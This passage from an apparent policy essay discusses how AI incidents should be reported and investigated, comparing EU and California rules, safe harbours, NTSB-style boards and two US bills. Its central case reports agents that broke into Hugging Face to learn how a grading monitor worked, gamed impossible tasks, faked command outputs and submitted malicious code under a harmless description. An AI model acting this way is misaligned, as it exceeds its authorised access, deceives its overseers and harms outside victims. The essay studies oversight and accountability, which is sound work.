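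Tool records can help explain other failures. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that offers generic advice because a limit on requests stopped it from opening the customer's order history. From the conversation alone, the agent might seem to have ignored the history.

The existing rules cover these records unevenly:

| Evidence | California | EU Act and code | Federal practices (voluntary) |
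|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | No general duty to keep them or hand them over | Signatories report the inputs and outputs that led to a serious incident, and keep their incident records for at least five years | Preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs |
| System documentation and access | Developers publish safety documents and keep any redacted parts for five years | The AI Office can demand technical documents and access to the model | Analyse root causes and write an after-action report |
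| Tool information | No specific duty | Included where it forms part of the chain of events | Reconstruct what the agents did |

The EU has the strongest binding powers. Its regulators can also interview employees, according to The Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But the code's five-year retention rule covers only information that a company gathers about an incident it knows of. It doesn't require providers to keep every customer's sessions, so a provider that deletes them after 30 days by default could still erase the evidence before anyone noticed the incident.

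The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, come closer to what investigators need. They will require providers and deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for Australia's welfare agency, which learned of its incident after 84 days. After a serious incident, the provider will also have to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. An agent that controls a power grid could fall under these rules, but the logs would cover only the high-risk system, not the laboratory's internal tests.

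Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance for these systems assumes one system caused each incident. That assumption could make incidents harder to trace. The paper cites pricing programs in Germany's fuel market, which pushed up prices by reacting to one another without any agreement. If three companies' agents had contributed to the blackout in this way, each company might regard its own part as too small to report.

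California's required contents are of little use for tracing. OpenAI could have satisfied them in a few sentences: the dates, the fact that models in internal use had entered another company's systems, and why that counted as a critical safety incident. An investigator would have learned who was responsible but could not have tested the claim or searched for other victims. A more useful first report would also include:

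- the exact model version and the number of running copies
- the accounts, server names and network addresses that the agents used
- the times of the main events, with the time zone and the accuracy of the clock
- the outside systems that the agents tried to reach, including failed attempts
- the logs that the company has saved, and the date when any others will expire

The company can provide most of these details within days, even if it does not yet know why the agents acted. In the Hugging Face case, a server name was the clue that pointed specifically to OpenAI. The company could explain the cause in a later report, as the EU code allows. GovAI similarly recommends that laws specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of identifying agents.

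The report should also reach the victim. Under California's law and the EU's reporting duty, it goes to officials, who may not pass it on. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI told Australia about its incident by emailing a general public inbox. A duty to contact the victim's security staff directly and copy the regulator would cost the company almost nothing.

### Fear of lawsuits

Developers worry that plaintiffs and prosecutors will use their reports against them. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Something like this has already happened, as OpenAI's own account of restarting its tests gave its opponents one of their better arguments. A company's lawyers may reasonably advise it to write as little as the law allows.

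To reassure companies, the EU code recognises that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis notes. This helps only to a limited extent, because a plaintiff can still use the facts in the report.

California protects companies that report incidents by exempting the reports from its public records law, so a competitor or plaintiff can't get a copy through a records request. A safe harbour goes further by limiting how anyone can use a report, or by reducing the penalty for a company that files one. GovAI recommends trying such arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.

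The effect of a safe harbour depends mainly on what it protects. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps a company's report to the government out of evidence, along with drafts created only to prepare it, but doesn't protect records that would have existed anyway. If AI law did the same, the blackout's victims could not quote the developer's report in court, but they could still demand the developer's logs and question its engineers. They would lose little, and the developer could describe its mistakes to the regulator more freely.

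A wider protection that excused the underlying conduct would be hard to justify after a disaster. US aviation sets a sensible limit. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional rule violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a licence suspension, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA also removes names from the reports, but this would work less well for AI because so few companies train the most advanced models that the details of an incident would often reveal the company.

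### Too many reports, and too many secrets

A law that covered near misses could flood regulators with reports. In the AI Security Institute's tests, about 8 per cent of runs included an unsanctioned action. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 test runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to Hardwareluxx, and initially found three intrusions into real systems. If the institute's rate applied to those runs, Anthropic would have had to report more than 11,000 of them under such a law. The rate probably doesn't apply, because different tests give agents different opportunities to misbehave, but the comparison shows how much the number of reports would depend on the threshold lawmakers set.

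Companies may also have to report one event under several laws. A&O Shearman notes that the Commission's draft guidance describes ways to reduce overlapping duties and "reporting fatigue". With a common form, a company could submit the facts once, and each authority could take the parts it needed.

A sensible compromise for near misses is to require prompt individual reports only when an agent gets past a security barrier or reaches an outside system without permission, and summaries of the rest every few months. The server takeover of 5 July would need its own report, while an agent's failed attempt to run a forbidden command would only be counted in a summary. According to Hennis, the EU code already has companies track near misses and reassess their safety measures if the near misses suggest that the risk is no longer acceptable. The code doesn't require a separate report for each one.

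Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing incident reports than to requiring them. A full report might reveal how a developer trains its models, or describe a security flaw that other companies have not yet fixed. The regulator can keep those parts confidential and release the rest. But it should not let a developer withhold the server names and times that a victim needs to search its own logs, since these reveal very little about how the model works.

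## Who investigates: developers, contractors or a public board

A reporting law gives officials the developer's account of an incident, which somebody still has to check. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI investigated itself and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. It also let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, study how the agents had behaved, and their review came out alongside OpenAI's report. No US agency has the job of explaining such incidents the way the NTSB explains plane crashes.

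A contractor brings skill, but the client usually decides what becomes public. US companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, hoping to keep the findings out of lawsuits. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of a lawsuit.

### Six days at OpenAI

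OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate and agreed the terms with them in advance. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

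The review covered seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. METR had already proposed close versions of six. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That is a fair question, but the answer could shift some of the responsibility to the people who wrote the test.

The researchers could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had investigated and repaired the damage. They also could not examine the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Most of these subjects bear directly on fault. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, who thinks the later attack probably matters more for judging how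 serious the incident was.

The researchers' understanding changed a great deal as OpenAI gave them more transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and written reasoning:

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too little known about how OpenAI had selected them for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The set turns out to hold only a minority of the activity connected with the attack |
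| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set covers over 90 per cent of the activity on the agents' message board |

On their last visit, the researchers learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was part of an agent's name. The agent they usually saw under that name had given other agents hundreds of assignments. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, which would have left the researchers with a badly mistaken view of how the agents organised themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it had no obligation to do so.

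### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's report covers May to July, while METR's examines one week in much more detail. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR also gave a different motive for the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up their message board. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

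A third finding is that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had made a command appear to return something it had not. All the cases METR found were small tests, but they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have meant only attempts to change earlier entries, and METR did not see any of those succeed either.

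Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the instructions its staff gave the agents. METR supplied some of the missing detail. The instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. This makes it harder to argue that the agents simply followed orders.

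The review's main weakness is that AI did much of the reading. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it deliberately. Another developer's model, or an open-weight model running inside OpenAI's offices, would have been a better choice for the analysis.

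METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies. Its researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR was honest to publish this, and its admission is a strong argument for an investigator that can work without a developer's invitation.

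OpenAI has since offered better terms for routine assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements the company signed with four outside groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements still fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. They also do not commit the company to any particular access after an incident.

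### What different levels of access can establish

What an investigator can conclude depends heavily on what they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, illustrate this with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

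| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer (full access) | Parameters, training data and logs | Corrupted training examples are linked to the steering | High |
| Financial firm (partial access) | Instructions, stored documents, tool records | Its stored documents alone do not reproduce the steering, and its policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
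| Regulator (outside access) | The assistant's outputs, and whatever the others hand over | The steering was systematic, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

The ratings are illustrative, since nobody has yet tested the scheme on real investigations. But the example shows a conflict of interest, because the only party that can confirm that the fault lay in the model is the company that might have to pay for it.

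Even full access does not give investigators proof of cause. To link behaviour to training data, they estimate how the model would have behaved if it had never seen certain examples. Retraining the model without those examples would test this directly, but that is usually too expensive for a large model, so investigators rely on approximations. The results depend on the method's assumptions, and another team may be unable to reproduce them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore treat such findings as indicators that investigators must weigh with other evidence.

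METR had something close to partial access. It could read the agents' written reasoning and question staff, but it could not run the prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented METR from giving the agents solvable tasks to see whether they still cheated. METR's conclusion that impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating therefore rests on what they wrote and did. An investigator with the power to demand access might still be able to arrange a supervised test of the encrypted prototype.

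The provider may also have updated the model since the incident, so a regulator with only outside access may be testing a different model from the one that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed action to the exact model version and settings behind it.

### How the NTSB works

An airline cannot choose whether the NTSB investigates a crash, or which week the board may examine. The board can subpoena documents and testimony. Federal rules also require the aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, recorders and records until investigators take charge of or release them. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be a duty to preserve the logs, the model version and the surrounding software.

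The NTSB relies on companies for much of its technical knowledge. It can make the airline, the manufacturer and the unions parties to an investigation, and their specialists work in groups led by NTSB staff. The companies cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They can propose findings, but the board writes its own.

An investigating board can remove a company from an inquiry for breaking the board's rules. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account of the causes. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

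At the end of an investigation, the board names a probable cause and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. A federal law bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, but the investigators' separate factual reports can still be used. After the hypothetical blackout, a jury could learn when the agent sent each breaker command, but could not read the board's opinion that the lack of human approval was the probable cause.

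If the attorney general decides that a crash looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. That decision would often be difficult after an AI incident, because an agent run by a criminal and one that escaped from a laboratory's test can look the same on the first day. In July, Hugging Face first suspected a malicious user.

### Candour and accountability

OpenAI has never published why its on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. Suppose one of them had noticed the danger but expected trouble for interrupting an important test. Knowing this would be very useful to other laboratories, which could change how they treat people who stop tests. It would be just as useful to a plaintiff, so the company's lawyers would probably advise the staff member to say as little as possible.

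The NTSB's rules would help her only a little. They protect the board's conclusions, but the board often publishes its interviews, and plaintiffs can still question her under oath. The US Air Force goes further by holding two investigations after a serious crash. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality and use what they learn to prevent another accident. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for the public and for any claims. The safety investigators pass on the physical and factual evidence, but not the confidential statements.

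An AI board could promise confidentiality to individual employees who give it information. Victims would lose some evidence, but perhaps not much, because an engineer facing a lawsuit might not volunteer the information anyway. The promise should not cover the company's logs, emails or test results. These records existed before the inquiry, so the company did not need a promise of confidentiality to create them, and victims may have no other way to prove carelessness.

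Some people will find an investigation without blame hard to accept after many deaths, but other bodies can work alongside the board. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB explained what had gone wrong while prosecutors decided separately whom to charge. The weakness in that case was that the prosecutor cleared Uber before the NTSB had published its findings on the company's safety management.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

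The United States has already tried a similar board for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government and private companies.

In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported on Chinese hackers who had read US officials' email through a flaw in Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers obtained the key they used, and had corrected it only after the board asked repeatedly. Investigators of an AI incident may need to question a developer just as persistently about its explanation of its model's behaviour.

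But the board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Some of its members worked for technology companies with an interest in the incidents it reviewed. It never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, a Russian espionage campaign that Biden's order had assigned as its first case. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

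### The two bills

In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* and SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describe its main provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that on 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board.

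| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Independent federal body | Inside CISA, the cybersecurity agency |
| Members | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Subjects | Major incidents in federal civilian systems and in others, especially critical infrastructure; also near misses | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI or cyberterrorism |
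| Decision to investigate | Board looks into major incidents | Majority vote, using published criteria |
| Evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information |
| Results | Public findings and recommendations | Causes and recommendations, with no finding of civil or criminal liability |

Neither board would be a regulator. Markey's bill would also set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses.

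The Luttrell and Torres board and Markey's bill would probably both cover a blackout. The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case because a company that hosts AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The board could investigate it if most members considered it major. Markey's bill might cover it as a near miss, which would be useful because the point of studying such an incident is to prevent a larger one.

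Markey's design looks stronger, mainly because its board would be independent and could issue subpoenas. CISA helped write the voluntary practices for laboratories that train and test agents, so a board inside CISA might have to judge CISA's own advice. Congress faced this problem with the NTSB, which began inside the Department of Transportation, and made it fully independent in 1975. Legal independence has limits, though, as the White House showed in May 2025 when it removed an NTSB member before his term had ended.

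Both bills will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers and that incoming committee leaders have promised their own investigations of AI companies. Committees can issue subpoenas too, but their members' need to win elections could influence their investigations.

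### Would a board be worth having?

OpenAI already faces investigations by state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, the Senate and the EU's AI Office. Most of these bodies are looking for violations, and none has the main task of explaining the incident. An AI board's investigation might duplicate some of their work, but Congress could limit this by giving it priority over other agencies' inquiries, as federal law does for NTSB investigations. The board could then secure the evidence first and share the factual parts.

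Finding staff would be harder. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that AI forensics lacks the trained investigators and mature tools of older fields, and laboratories can pay far more than a government agency. The board could borrow engineers from the developer, as the NTSB does, but would need enough of its own experts to notice when those engineers were steering the investigation. A bill introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would recruit AI specialists to CISA from universities, national laboratories and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

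Developers will also object that investigators could expose their trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, is quoted in The Indian Express arguing that outsiders can be given access to AI systems because they already get it to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison is persuasive on access, but publication is more difficult because a useful explanation of an agent's behaviour may depend on how the company trained it. In METR's review, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private report had contained over 100. A public board could still withhold real secrets, but the board would decide what to withhold, rather than the company under investigation.

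A US subpoena would do little against a developer in China with no American office. In aviation, a treaty addresses this problem. When a French-built airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB leads the investigation and French investigators take part. No comparable treaty covers AI. A US board could still obtain records from American victims and hosting companies, and if the foreign model were open-weight, the board could download the parameters and test them without anyone's permission. Without the training data, though, it might never learn why the model behaved as it did.
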